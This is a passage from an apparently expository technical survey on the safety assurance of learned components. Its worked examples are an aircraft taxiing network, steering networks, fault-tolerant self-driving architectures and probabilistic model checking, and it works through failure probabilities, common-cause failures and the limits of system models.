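# Assuring learned components in safety-critical systems by analysing models of their runtime behaviour

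## What has to be assured, and what a system model is

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed it for parts that break and for software that programmers write from a specification. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody can check it line by line against a specification. Engineers often write a system model instead, which is a mathematical description of the whole machine and its surroundings. They put the network's errors into the model as probabilities and calculate how often the machine will fail. The calculation is fairly easy, but it is harder to know how far to trust the result.

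### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experimental system that Boeing has been developing to keep an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet turns each picture into two numbers. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and that line in degrees. A controller uses these numbers to steer the aircraft, and the camera then takes a picture from the new position. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the system senses next.

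A specification for TaxiNet such as "recognise the centre line in any image" has to cover every possible input. Each image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than half a million digits. Nearly all of them are noise. Nobody has a rule that picks out the images that show a taxiway (perhaps wet, at dusk, with half the paint worn off) and gives the right distance and angle for each, and anyone who had one would not need to train a network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, states the difficulty formally. The network is a function f from inputs to answers, and it is correct if it agrees with the true function g on every input, but g is usually unknown. Labelled test images give g at only some thousands of points. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*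 (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to write down, and attributes it partly to the system's unpredictable surroundings.

"Never leave the taxiway", by contrast, can be stated precisely. Păsăreanu and colleagues' industrial partner gave them a version in which the cross-track error must never exceed 8 metres. It also limits the heading error to 35 degrees, because an aircraft that has turned further is hard to manoeuvre back. Both limits can be checked by measuring the aircraft's position and heading.

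Somebody still has to set the limit of acceptable behaviour, and the right choice isn't obvious. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), an earlier study of TaxiNet, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. The researchers loosened it for tests that began up to 8 metres off the line, giving the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. A stationary aircraft on the centre line satisfies all these requirements without taxiing at all. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues allow for this in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), where a system can fail either by breaking its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

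The same paper defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong state inside the system, and a failure as a departure from correct service that someone outside can observe. Many errors never become failures. In the taxiing system, a wrong estimate from TaxiNet is an error, and leaving the taxiway is a failure. TaxiNet's average error on the partner's pictures was about 1.2 metres in distance and 7.9 degrees in heading, but we can't tell from these averages whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway. A bad estimate from one picture may do no harm if the next estimate is good, while small errors in the same direction may take the aircraft off the taxiway when it is near the edge. The outcome depends on the controller, the aircraft's motion and the order in which the errors occur, so the analysis has to cover the whole loop.

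### Reliability, safety and the conditions of use

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Electropedia expresses it as a probability, written R(t₁, t₂) for the interval from t₁ to t₂. The failure rate is the number of failures per hour of operation, or per kilometre. If the rate is a constant λ, the reliability over a time t is e^(−λt), and for small λt the probability of failure is close to λt.

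Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, not of all risk, because every moving machine carries some risk. Safety and reliability often increase together, but a system can have one without the other. An aircraft that stops when it detects dirt on its camera lens is safe but, at that moment, not reliable. An aircraft that follows the centre line exactly but hits another aircraft has met its requirement and still hurt people. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the mathematics is the same for both, with a reliability claim concerning the probability of failures and a safety claim concerning the probability of failures that affect safety.

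"Under given conditions" carries more weight for a learned component than for a valve. Two terms make the phrase precise. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry and wet taxiways by daylight at named airports. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Pai shows why the profile is indispensable. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so the same picture always produces the same answer, right or wrong, and there is nothing random about its mistakes. Chance enters with the pictures. Pai therefore defines the network's probability of failure as

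P(failure) = Σ Pr(x) · w(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x, Pr(x) is the relative frequency of x in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose a network errs on 10 percent of pictures of wet taxiways and 0.1 percent of pictures of dry ones. At an airport where 5 percent of the pictures show a wet surface, its failure probability is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 6 in 1,000. At a rainier airport, where 30 percent do, the same network's failure probability is about 31 in 1,000. A difference between the inputs in use and those on which engineers trained or measured the network is called a distribution shift. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that there is none.

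### Numerical targets and their reach

For large airliners in the United States, the official limits on failure probability are in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sorts failure conditions by severity and sets an upper limit for each class. For cars, the best-known figures come from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) summarises the standard, which grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity level, with D the most demanding) according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how well a driver could control it. The standard gives hardware fault rates in "fit", where one fit is one fault in a billion hours.

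| Source | Class | Upper limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Major | about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | one failure condition |
| FAA | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | one failure condition |
| FAA | Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | one failure condition |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B and C | 100 fit (10⁻⁷ per hour) | random hardware failures that violate a safety goal |
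| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | 10 fit (10⁻⁸ per hour) | random hardware failures that violate a safety goal |

One event in a billion hours is one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous operation. The figure is a limit for each catastrophic failure condition, though people often mistake it for the permitted crash rate of an airliner. According to the FAA's history of the number, in the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so the authority assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adds that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the condition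 can occur. In addition, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, apart from a few narrow exceptions.

The rule covers taxiing, as long as the aircraft is in service. The limit for a system like TaxiNet would depend on what happens when it fails and who is there to notice. Pai analyses a related system, whose network detects "No Entry" signs and warns the pilots. Because the pilots are still looking out of the window, losing the warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. After Pai divides that limit among the possible causes, the learned component is allowed a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight of failing to detect signs, which is far less strict than one in a billion. Without the pilots, the failure would have to be classified again.

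The car figures have a narrower scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of the part on hardware, covers random hardware failures and explicitly excludes the system's nominal performance. (Schildbach worked from the 2011 edition; Texas Instruments (2020), a chipmaker, lists the same limits.) If the camera and chip work but the network fails to detect a pedestrian, no hardware has failed, so the miss doesn't count against the 10-fit budget. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that perform inadequately even though nothing has failed. Its central notion is the acceptance criterion. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard's own example of a criterion is stated as collisions per distance caused by late or missed detections. A second notion is the validation target, a value that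 engineers use to argue that they have met the criterion. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews the work on such targets and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. The wet and dry taxiways above show why this gap is a problem.

Safety engineers disagree about whether any target of this kind suits a network. Aviation and car standards set no failure rates for software because software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, caused by mistakes in requirements or code, and the remedy is a disciplined development process. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends this objection to machine learning, arguing that techniques made for random breakdowns do not apply there and cannot uncover design flaws. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related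 Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) disagrees, arguing that systematic faults add to the overall failure rate whether or not anyone counts them, that some will remain in any trained component, and that engineers can estimate how often the remaining ones become active.

Pai's definition seems to settle the narrow question of whether a network has a failure probability at all. It has one once someone specifies the operational profile. Much of the objectors' case still stands, though. The probability gives no information about why the network errs or what redesign would correct the errors, and it will be wrong if the profile is wrong.

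### A system model with three states

Many system models in this field are Markov chains. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. The FAA accepts Markov analysis and recommends it where simpler diagrams of failure combinations become unwieldy.

A toy version of the taxiing aircraft needs three states: working, safely stopped and harmed. Let one step be a minute of taxiing. From "working", the aircraft

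- keeps working with probability 0.98,
- stops safely with probability 0.019,
- comes to harm with probability 0.001.

The other two states are final, so once there the aircraft stays. What is the probability h that a working aircraft, left to taxi until one or the other happens, ends in harm? In the next minute it either comes to harm at once, or stops safely and never will, or is still working and faces the same probability h as before. So

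h = 0.001 + 0.019 × 0 + 0.98 × h

which gives 0.02 × h = 0.001, and h = 0.05. One such aircraft in twenty ends in harm.

Over a ten-minute taxi run, the probability that the system is still working at the end is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. This is its reliability over ten minutes. In the other 18 percent of runs the system leaves the working state, and one in twenty of those runs ends in harm, so the probability of harm within ten minutes is about 0.9 percent. Suppose the engineers add a check that turns half of the harmful events into safe stops, so that the probability per minute is 0.0005 for harm and 0.0195 for stopping. The reliability stays at 0.82 but the probability of harm halves, a change that a single figure for "how well the system works" would hide.

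Chains for real systems have too many states to analyse by hand, so software called a probabilistic model checker builds and solves the equations. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one on a chain that includes TaxiNet's measured error rates.

### Calculation, numbers and match

The answer of 5 percent could be wrong in three separate ways, and people who argue about such results often have different ones in mind. The FAA's circular lists these in one sentence: an analysis is "only as accurate as the assumptions, data, and analytical techniques it uses".

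Is the calculation right? Someone might make an algebra mistake, or report the figure for ten minutes as the figure for all time. This is the easiest of the three questions to settle, because a second person or program can repeat the calculation.

The numbers put into the model may be wrong. Suppose engineers estimated the 0.001 by watching 1,000 minutes of taxiing, in which they saw one harmful event. If the true probability were 0.004, a trial of that length would still show one event or none about 9 percent of the time. Using 0.004 with the same probability of stopping raises h from 5 percent to 17 percent. More data reduces this uncertainty, provided it comes from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

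The system model has to match the world. The toy chain has no memory, so it treats each minute as equally dangerous, but glare from low sun can persist from one estimate to the next. If harm takes two wrong estimates in a row, 1 percent of estimates are wrong, and errors are independent, a given pair is wrong with probability 0.0001. If glare persists, so that half of all wrong estimates are followed by another, the probability is 0.005, which is fifty times higher. The arithmetic and the 1 percent are correct in both cases. The mistake lies in the structure of the chain, so collecting more pictures to measure the 1 percent more precisely would not fix it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* places doubt about structure at the top of its scale of uncertainty, at the level where reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible.

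When nobody can validate critical data or assumptions, the FAA says the applicant should build in extra conservatism or show that the conclusion hardly changes when the doubtful items change. An estimate is conservative if it is never more favourable than the truth, and it stays conservative only as long as its own assumptions hold.

Evidence on these questions comes from calculations on the system's architecture, model checking, comparisons of predictions with the running system, mathematical proofs about the network, tests on recorded or simulated data, service records, and runtime monitoring of the network. Engineers assemble this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, the industry had not agreed by 2023 on which set of methods is sufficient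 for a learned component.

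## Predicting reliability from the system's architecture

The toy chain for the taxiing aircraft assumed a 0.001 probability of harm per minute. Engineers designing an unbuilt machine have to work out such probabilities from its parts. They want them early because changing a design costs less than modifying a fleet already in use. The analyst lists the parts, records which of them depend on which, gives each one a probability of failing, and describes how it can fail.

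If components fail independently, most of the calculation consists of multiplying the success probabilities of components that are all needed, and the failure probabilities of components that can replace each other. Suppose steering needs a camera, a network and a controller, which get through a trip without failing with probabilities 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9999. Steering then works with probability 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 0.989. A perfect camera would raise this only to 0.990, because the network causes most of the failures. If the designers instead add a spare network that can take over, both networks fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and steering works with probability 0.9988.

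The spare only helps if the system detects that the main network has failed. A crash is easy to detect because the computer stops sending output. But a network that misreads an image still produces a steering angle, and a wrong angle is hard to tell from a correct one. So the analyst also needs to know how each part fails, and has to include in the model the voter, checker or switch that chooses between the parts.

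### A car described in Palladio

*Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023), a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe, extended this kind of analysis to systems with a learned component. It builds on Palladio, a language for describing software architectures, which Lanzinger, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe compactly in *Quantifying Software Correctness by Combining Architecture Modeling and Formal Program Analysis*. A Palladio description consists of components, each of which provides services and declares the services it needs from other components. Every service has a kind of flow chart that shows its branches, loops and calls to other services. A usage profile serves as the operational profile, and its probabilities come from measurements or an expert's estimate.

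The description also assigns the software to processors. In one of Scheerer's illustrations a processor runs for 150 hours on average before it fails, and repair takes 8 hours, so it is out of action about 5 percent of the time. An older Palladio tool called PCM-Rel turns all this into the probability that one run of the system succeeds. It goes through every combination ψ of working and broken hardware, finds the probability of success for each, and weights it by how likely the combination is:

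P(success) = Σ P(success | ψ) · P(ψ)

If a system has one processor that is up 95 percent of the time, and its software succeeds in 99 percent of runs while the processor is up and in none while it is down, the system's predicted reliability is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0, or about 0.94.

PCM-Rel has three types of failure, in hardware, software and communication links. Scheerer added a fourth type, whose probability varies with the conditions around the system, because a fixed probability does not suit a neural network whose errors depend on the light and the weather.

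Palladio analyses also need failure probabilities for ordinary software, which are often an expert's estimates. Lanzinger and colleagues replaced these estimates with probabilities derived from proofs about the code. For each service, a proof tool finds a set of inputs for which it can prove that the code meets its contract. The usage profile then gives the probability that all inputs in a run fall within these sets. The result is conservative because inputs that the tool could not settle count as failures. The method needs a written contract for each piece of code, so it can cover the controller and the voter but not a network that nobody knows how to specify.

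### Brightness, blur and the steering network

Scheerer's sensitivity model is a table that gives the probability that a network's output is good under each combination of observable conditions, such as whether the image is dark or blurred. The model uses these conditions because they are much easier to detect while a car is driving than an incorrect steering angle, which no on-board system can identify with certainty. An expert can fill in the table, or engineers can derive it by altering the network's inputs and observing how the outputs change.

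Scheerer tried the method on two networks from a public competition run by Udacity, an online school, in which teams trained networks to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. The two networks, Rambo and Chauffeur, came second and third out of ten entries and differ considerably in design. Rambo combines three image-processing networks that use the differences between consecutive images, while Chauffeur extracts 100 features from each image and predicts the angle from the features of the last 100 images.

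The competition's final test set has 5,614 images with their correct angles. Scheerer's program randomly chose whether to blur each image, change its brightness by adding or subtracting a constant from every pixel, or do both. It then calculated each network's root-mean-square error for every condition. On the unaltered images, the error was 0.0577 for Chauffeur and 0.0568 for Rambo, about 6 percent of the largest possible angle on the competition's scale of −1 to 1.

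A steering angle is never simply right or wrong, so these errors still had to become probabilities. Scheerer used the formula

success = 1 − E / (λ · Ē)

where E is the network's error in the given condition, Ē is the average error of the compared networks on the unaltered images, and λ is a scaling factor, set to 20. If E exceeds λ · Ē, success is 0. The formula gives the following table, in which the last column is for a system that runs both networks and averages their angles.

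| Image | Assumed frequency | Chauffeur | Rambo | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp, normal light | 0.28 | 0.9448 | 0.9456 | 0.9596 |
| sharp, dark | 0.21 | 0.9330 | 0.9411 | 0.9562 |
| sharp, bright | 0.21 | 0.9305 | 0.9434 | 0.9543 |
| blurred, normal light | 0.12 | 0.9347 | 0.9365 | 0.9542 |
| blurred, dark | 0.09 | 0.9374 | 0.9462 | 0.9561 |
| blurred, bright | 0.09 | 0.9248 | 0.9435 | 0.9523 |

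These numbers are calculated from each network's error, so they aren't success rates. Nobody counted the images on which the car would have left its lane. Chauffeur's 0.9448 is its error of 0.0577 divided by about 1.045 and subtracted from 1. With λ at 40 instead of 20, the same network on the same images would score 0.972, and its "failure probability" would halve. Adding a bad network to the comparison would also raise Chauffeur's score, by raising Ē. The table is good for comparing conditions and networks, but it gives no basis for estimating how often steering fails.

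The frequencies come from a system model of the environment, which Scheerer writes as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. It is unrelated to neural networks. A dynamic Bayesian network adds tables for how each variable changes from one moment to the next, so a dark image can make another dark image likely. It could represent lasting glare, which the toy chain could not. Scheerer assumed that 30 percent of images are blurred, 30 percent dark and 30 percent bright, and that blur and brightness are independent. On a real road, blur and darkness would probably go together, since a camera needs a longer exposure in poor light and the car's motion then smears the image. An extra arrow between brightness and blur would capture this if there were data to set the probabilities.

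Weighting Chauffeur's column by the frequencies gives an overall success probability of 0.9356, and Rambo's gives 0.9429.

### What the safeguards gained

An architectural safeguard, in Scheerer's sense, can change either the network's inputs or its table. A filter placed before the network cleans up the images, which changes how often each row of the table applies but not the table's contents. Averaging several networks, a form of n-version programming, replaces the table with a better one.

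Scheerer put each variant into a generic car architecture assembled from published designs, with sensors, planning software, brakes and steering, and changed only the steering predictor. Scheerer also included two hypothetical networks, one always right and one always wrong, as extremes for comparison.

| Steering predictor | Predicted success of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 0.9170 |
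| Chauffeur with filter | 0.9183 |
| Rambo | 0.9242 |
| Rambo with filter | 0.9249 |
| Average of both | 0.9372 |
| Always right | 0.9798 |

Scheerer assumed that the filter removes all blur, but it made almost no difference because, as the sensitivity table shows, blur barely hurt these networks. In dark images, both networks scored slightly better with blur than without. Averaging helped more than the filter. The comparison favours both safeguards, however, because Scheerer assumed that the added filter and voter never fail, in order to isolate their effect on the network's errors.

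Scheerer found no comparable tool and had no car against which to check the predictions, so the validation tested whether they were plausible. A system with a more accurate network should be predicted to be more reliable, both overall and in each condition. The results met this requirement throughout.

The requirement was easy to meet. Dividing each system figure by the success probability of its steering predictor always gives 0.98, which is also the figure for the car with a perfect network. In this architecture a run succeeds only if steering and everything else succeed, so the tool in effect multiplies each network's success probability by the same positive constant, which cannot change their order. The test is evidence that the calculation is right, since a programming mistake could have changed the order, but it is not evidence that the inputs are right. If the true failure probabilities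 were ten times smaller or three times larger, every plausibility check would give the same result.

In a further test, the car could switch the filter on and off while driving. Scheerer simulated 150 sequences of 100 steps and added up the predicted success probabilities, for a possible total of 15,000. With Chauffeur, never using the filter gave 13,647, using it whenever the picture was blurred gave 13,663, and switching it at random gave 13,664. Scheerer concluded that the filter was not worth having. One of the plausibility checks failed at first in this experiment. Under random switching, Chauffeur seemed to beat the more accurate Rambo on an estimate of long-run reward, by 80.5 to 79.2. Rambo came out ahead only when Scheerer simulated 20,000 steps, because the simulation noise had previously been larger than the difference between the networks.

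*Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes an earlier, similar method. It uses a Bayesian network to compare two designs for a car's perception system, which has to find objects, label every pixel and estimate distances. One design uses a separate network for each task. The other, called end-to-end, has a shared first part that processes the image for all three. Serban and colleagues measured the networks' uncertainty on a public dataset of street scenes, and counted an answer as highly uncertain if it was at least as uncertain as the least uncertain wrong answer. When noise disturbed the distance estimates, the planning software received uncertain information about 10 percent less often with separate networks. The end-to-end design did better once such noise made the distance estimate uncertain more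 than about 70 percent of the time.

This method outputs the probability that the planner is uncertain, which is different from the probability that the car does something dangerous. Serban and colleagues also point out that an ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain loops. Scheerer's dynamic version can follow the environment through time, but in the driving example a wrong steering angle does not move the car, and so does not change the next picture. Neither system model therefore covers the closed loop or can show whether the car stays on the road.

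### Failures that several channels share

The calculation for spare parts assumed that the two networks fail independently, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a system has three complete channels, each wrong with probability 0.001, and a voter that follows any two that agree. The vote is wrong when at least two channels are wrong. If the channels err independently, the probability of a wrong vote is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million.

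Now suppose that 10 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that makes all three channels fail at once, such as low sun shining into every camera. These common-cause failures have probability 0.0001, and voting does not protect against them. The remaining 90 percent contribute 3 × 0.0009², or about 2.4 in a million, so the total probability of failure is roughly 1 in 10,000.

| Share of failures common to all channels | Probability that the vote is wrong | Improvement over one channel |
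|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000003 | 330 times |
| 1 percent | 0.000013 | 77 times |
| 10 percent | 0.00010 | 10 times |
| 50 percent | 0.00050 | 2 times |

Adding channels does not remove the limit. If a tenth of failures are shared, even a hundred channels would fail together once in 10,000 times. The share of common failures therefore matters more than the number of channels, and is much harder to determine.

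For ordinary software, the classic evidence comes from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem, not because they copied from each other but because certain inputs were difficult for everyone.

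Networks have more in common than those programmers did, since they often learn from the same images by the same methods. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found that image-recognition networks erred on the same pictures far more often than chance would explain, even when their architectures differed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two language models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A system that takes a majority vote among three models can detect when all three disagree, but it will accept a wrong answer that two of them share.

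Scheerer's two steering networks, Chauffeur and Rambo, look much better by comparison. Averaging two equally good predictors whose errors are unrelated divides the root-mean-square error by √2, which would reduce it from 0.057 to about 0.040. If the errors were identical, averaging would change nothing. Scheerer measured 0.0422, which implies a correlation of only about 0.09 between the two networks' errors. This low correlation benefits ordinary steering but is weaker evidence of safety, because it describes errors across all 5,614 images, and a crash is more likely to come from the few on which both networks are badly wrong. The overall correlation could be low even if the networks nearly always made their largest errors on the same images.

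The same problem affects designs in which one part drives and another checks it. Harm then occurs only if the driving part is wrong and the checker accepts its output. If the driving part is wrong with probability 0.001 and the checker misses 1 percent of errors, the probability of both is 1 in 100,000. But this holds only if the checker misses 1 percent of the errors the driving part actually makes. If most of those errors happen in fog, and the checker misses 30 percent of errors in fog, the probability is closer to 3 in 10,000. The share of errors that real monitors catch has to be measured by experiment.

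### Four designs for a motorway autopilot

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared four complete architectures for a car that drives itself on motorways. The car has Level 4 automation, so nobody supervises it inside its operational design domain. It can't hand over to a driver when something breaks, so it must keep enough control to stop itself.

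An industry working group had selected the four designs as representative. Each design combines complex parts, which perceive the road and plan the driving, with simple parts, such as voters and switches, which engineers can verify completely. In all four, the car stores a stopping manoeuvre in advance and carries it out when it has no trustworthy plan left.

In triple modular redundancy, three channels each do the whole driving task with different software, and two identical voters compare the results. Since different software never produces exactly the same trajectory, the voters only require the results to be similar. Three healthy channels can still disagree, for instance if one would pass an obstacle on the left, one would pass it on the right, and one would brake. The voters then find no majority and trigger the stored stop. If two channels have stopped sending results, the voters follow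 the remaining one, whether or not its result is correct.

In the channel-wise doer/checker/fallback design, the doer drives the car, the fallback continuously plans a safe stop, and the checker checks the plans of both against its own picture of the surroundings. If the checker rejects the doer's plan, simple decision units switch to the fallback. The car stops once any of the three complex systems is known to have failed.

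The layer-wise design gives the doer and the fallback a checker each, which makes four complex parts. If the fallback or its checker fails, the car keeps driving with the doer and its checker.

AD-EYE, the fourth design, has a main channel that drives and a supervisor that uses a simpler view of the road to set limits on the main channel. If the main channel breaks these limits, a fallback takes over, but nothing checks the fallback's plans.

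Drago and colleagues described each design as a stochastic activity network, a graphical notation from which software can build and solve the equations. As in the toy chain, the car is working, has stopped safely, or has reached an unsafe state. Every complex part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and every simple part at 10⁻⁶ per hour. The other inputs were as follows.

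| Input | Baseline | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complex-part failures that are independent | 0.875 | from about 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Probability that a failed complex part sends wrong output instead of going silent | 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Probability that the stored stop succeeds | 0.85 | 0.75 and 0.95 |
| Rate at which three healthy channels disagree (triple redundancy only) | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour | none |

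All these numbers are assumptions. Drago and colleagues say there are no established reference data for setting architecture-specific failure rates, so they used equal rates to avoid favouring any design arbitrarily. The other values are preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with the working group.

### Which design is best

The answer depends on what the buyer wants to know. The table shows the order under the baseline values, where "TMR" means triple modular redundancy at low, medium or high disagreement.

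| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: no unsafe state within 35,000 hours | Layer-wise | Channel-wise, TMR low, AD-EYE, TMR medium | TMR high |
| Reliability: still working, and mean time to failure | TMR low and medium | Layer-wise, AD-EYE, channel-wise | TMR high |
| Probability that the car's life ends in a safe stop | AD-EYE | Channel-wise, then TMR high | Layer-wise, TMR low and medium |

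The layer-wise design is the safest over 35,000 hours, yet it is among the least likely to end its operation safely. This is because it keeps driving after its first failures. Fewer cars have therefore ended operation by a given date, but those that have are more damaged and more likely to have ended unsafely. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design stop early, when most of their parts still work.

For most purposes, the figure for a limited period is more useful than the ultimate outcome, which assumes that nobody ever repairs or scraps the car. Even 35,000 hours is a long time for a private car, nearly a century at an hour a day.

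The result for triple redundancy depends strongly on how often healthy channels are assumed to disagree. If they disagree at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and each disagreement triggers the stored stop, which fails 15 percent of the time, the car reaches an unsafe state by this route alone at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is higher than the failure rate of any of its parts. At 10⁻⁶ disagreements per hour, the rate falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the same architecture becomes one of the best. Engineers choosing between these designs should probably first measure how often healthy channels disagree, which requires three channels and a lot of recorded driving but no accident data.

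The mean time to failure can also rise when a system becomes less safe. When Drago and colleagues raised the probability that a failed part sends wrong output instead of going silent, AD-EYE's mean time to failure went up. Nothing checks AD-EYE's fallback, so if it starts to plan dangerous manoeuvres, the fault can go unnoticed, and the time the car then spends driving without a working reserve still counts as time before failure. The channel-wise design's mean time to failure also rose, but for a less worrying reason. A silent checker stops the car at once, whereas wrong output often leads to a controlled stop that takes a little longer.

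Scheerer found a similar reversal for a robot that works next to people, again using assumed error tables. On reliability alone, switching at random between a fast network and a more robust one ranked highest, and never switching ranked lowest. When response time was also considered, never switching ranked highest.

### How far the assumed rates carry

Drago and colleagues argue that the comparison between designs is sounder than the absolute figures. This is reasonable up to a point, because the designs react to failures differently and the analysis follows the consequences correctly. They also state that nobody has checked the results against real systems or experimental data.

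Two features of the system model limit even the comparison when the complex parts contain networks. First, failures in the model are permanent. This fits a computer that breaks down, but not a network that misses a pedestrian for two seconds and then detects the next one, and the analysis omits such temporary errors. Second, the failure rates are constant, whereas a network's error rate changes with the weather. Scheerer's table is an attempt to represent this variation.

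Repair and maintenance are also missing. *Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes* (Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko) shows how one might add them. Its Markov chain has a state for retraining the network, on a schedule or after errors appear, after which the network degrades more slowly. The rates are assumptions here too, and their units conflict, because the table labels every rate "per year" but describes one as monthly and others as lasting a few hours. These problems make the numerical results unusable, but one can still use the structure of the chain.

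The lack of repair also affects Drago and colleagues' findings on shared failures. Changing the share of independent failures did not change the designs' ranking by mean time to failure, and barely changed how often each ended safely. The cars lasted longer when more failures were shared, because each part's total failure rate was held fixed and failures that come in groups give fewer separate occasions to stop. For example, suppose a design has three complex parts and stops at the first failure. If 87.5 percent of failures are independent, the parts fail separately at a combined rate of 3 × 0.875 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and shared failures add 0.125 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 2.75 × 10⁻⁵. At 95 percent, the total is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

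Common causes can still dominate the risk when faults are repaired often. In a plain two-of-three vote with the baseline rates, each channel has a 26 percent chance of failing on its own over 35,000 hours without repair. The probability that two or more do so is 0.17, while the probability of a shared failure is only 0.04. On a ten-hour trip that starts with all channels working, two independent failures have a probability of about 2 in 100 million, and a shared failure about 1 in 80,000, more than 500 times as much. A car whose owner has faults repaired between trips is much closer to the second case, so its safety depends almost entirely on the share of failures that have a common cause. Drago and colleagues had to assume that share, and hardly anyone has measured it for networks that drive cars.

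## Model checking with measured error rates of the network

Drago and colleagues had to assume how often the complex parts of a car fail, and in Scheerer's driving example a wrong steering angle did not move the car. Other studies avoid both problems. Engineers run the network on labelled images, count how often it mistakes one situation for another, and use these frequencies in a Markov chain that covers the whole closed loop.

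### A car, a pavement and a confusion matrix

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) introduced the method with a small invented example. A car drives along a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement next to cell 57. The pavement contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and the network classifies it as one of the three at every step. The controller treats each classification as correct. It speeds up if the classification is "nothing", slows to a crawl if it is "object", and brakes to stop in cell 56 if it is "pedestrian".

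The model takes the network's error rates from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each possible estimate for each true state. In the example, when a pedestrian is present, the network reports a pedestrian in 10 of 15 cases, an object in 2 and nothing in 3.

Even with these error rates fixed, the chance of stopping depends heavily on the car's speed. A car that never exceeds one cell per step can stop at once, so only the last report before the pavement matters, and the car stops with probability 10/15, or 0.67. A car that starts at ten cells per step has just enough road to stop if it slows down at every step. It needs nine reports of either a pedestrian or an object and then a correct final report, which has probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. Badithela and colleagues give 0.895, which misplaces the decimal point.

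Tuning the network to miss fewer pedestrians doesn't solve the problem either, because it then reports more pedestrians who are not there. The car stops beside an empty pavement, which breaks another of its requirements. Badithela and colleagues concluded that no single performance measure is the right one to maximise.

### TaxiNet as a table of probabilities

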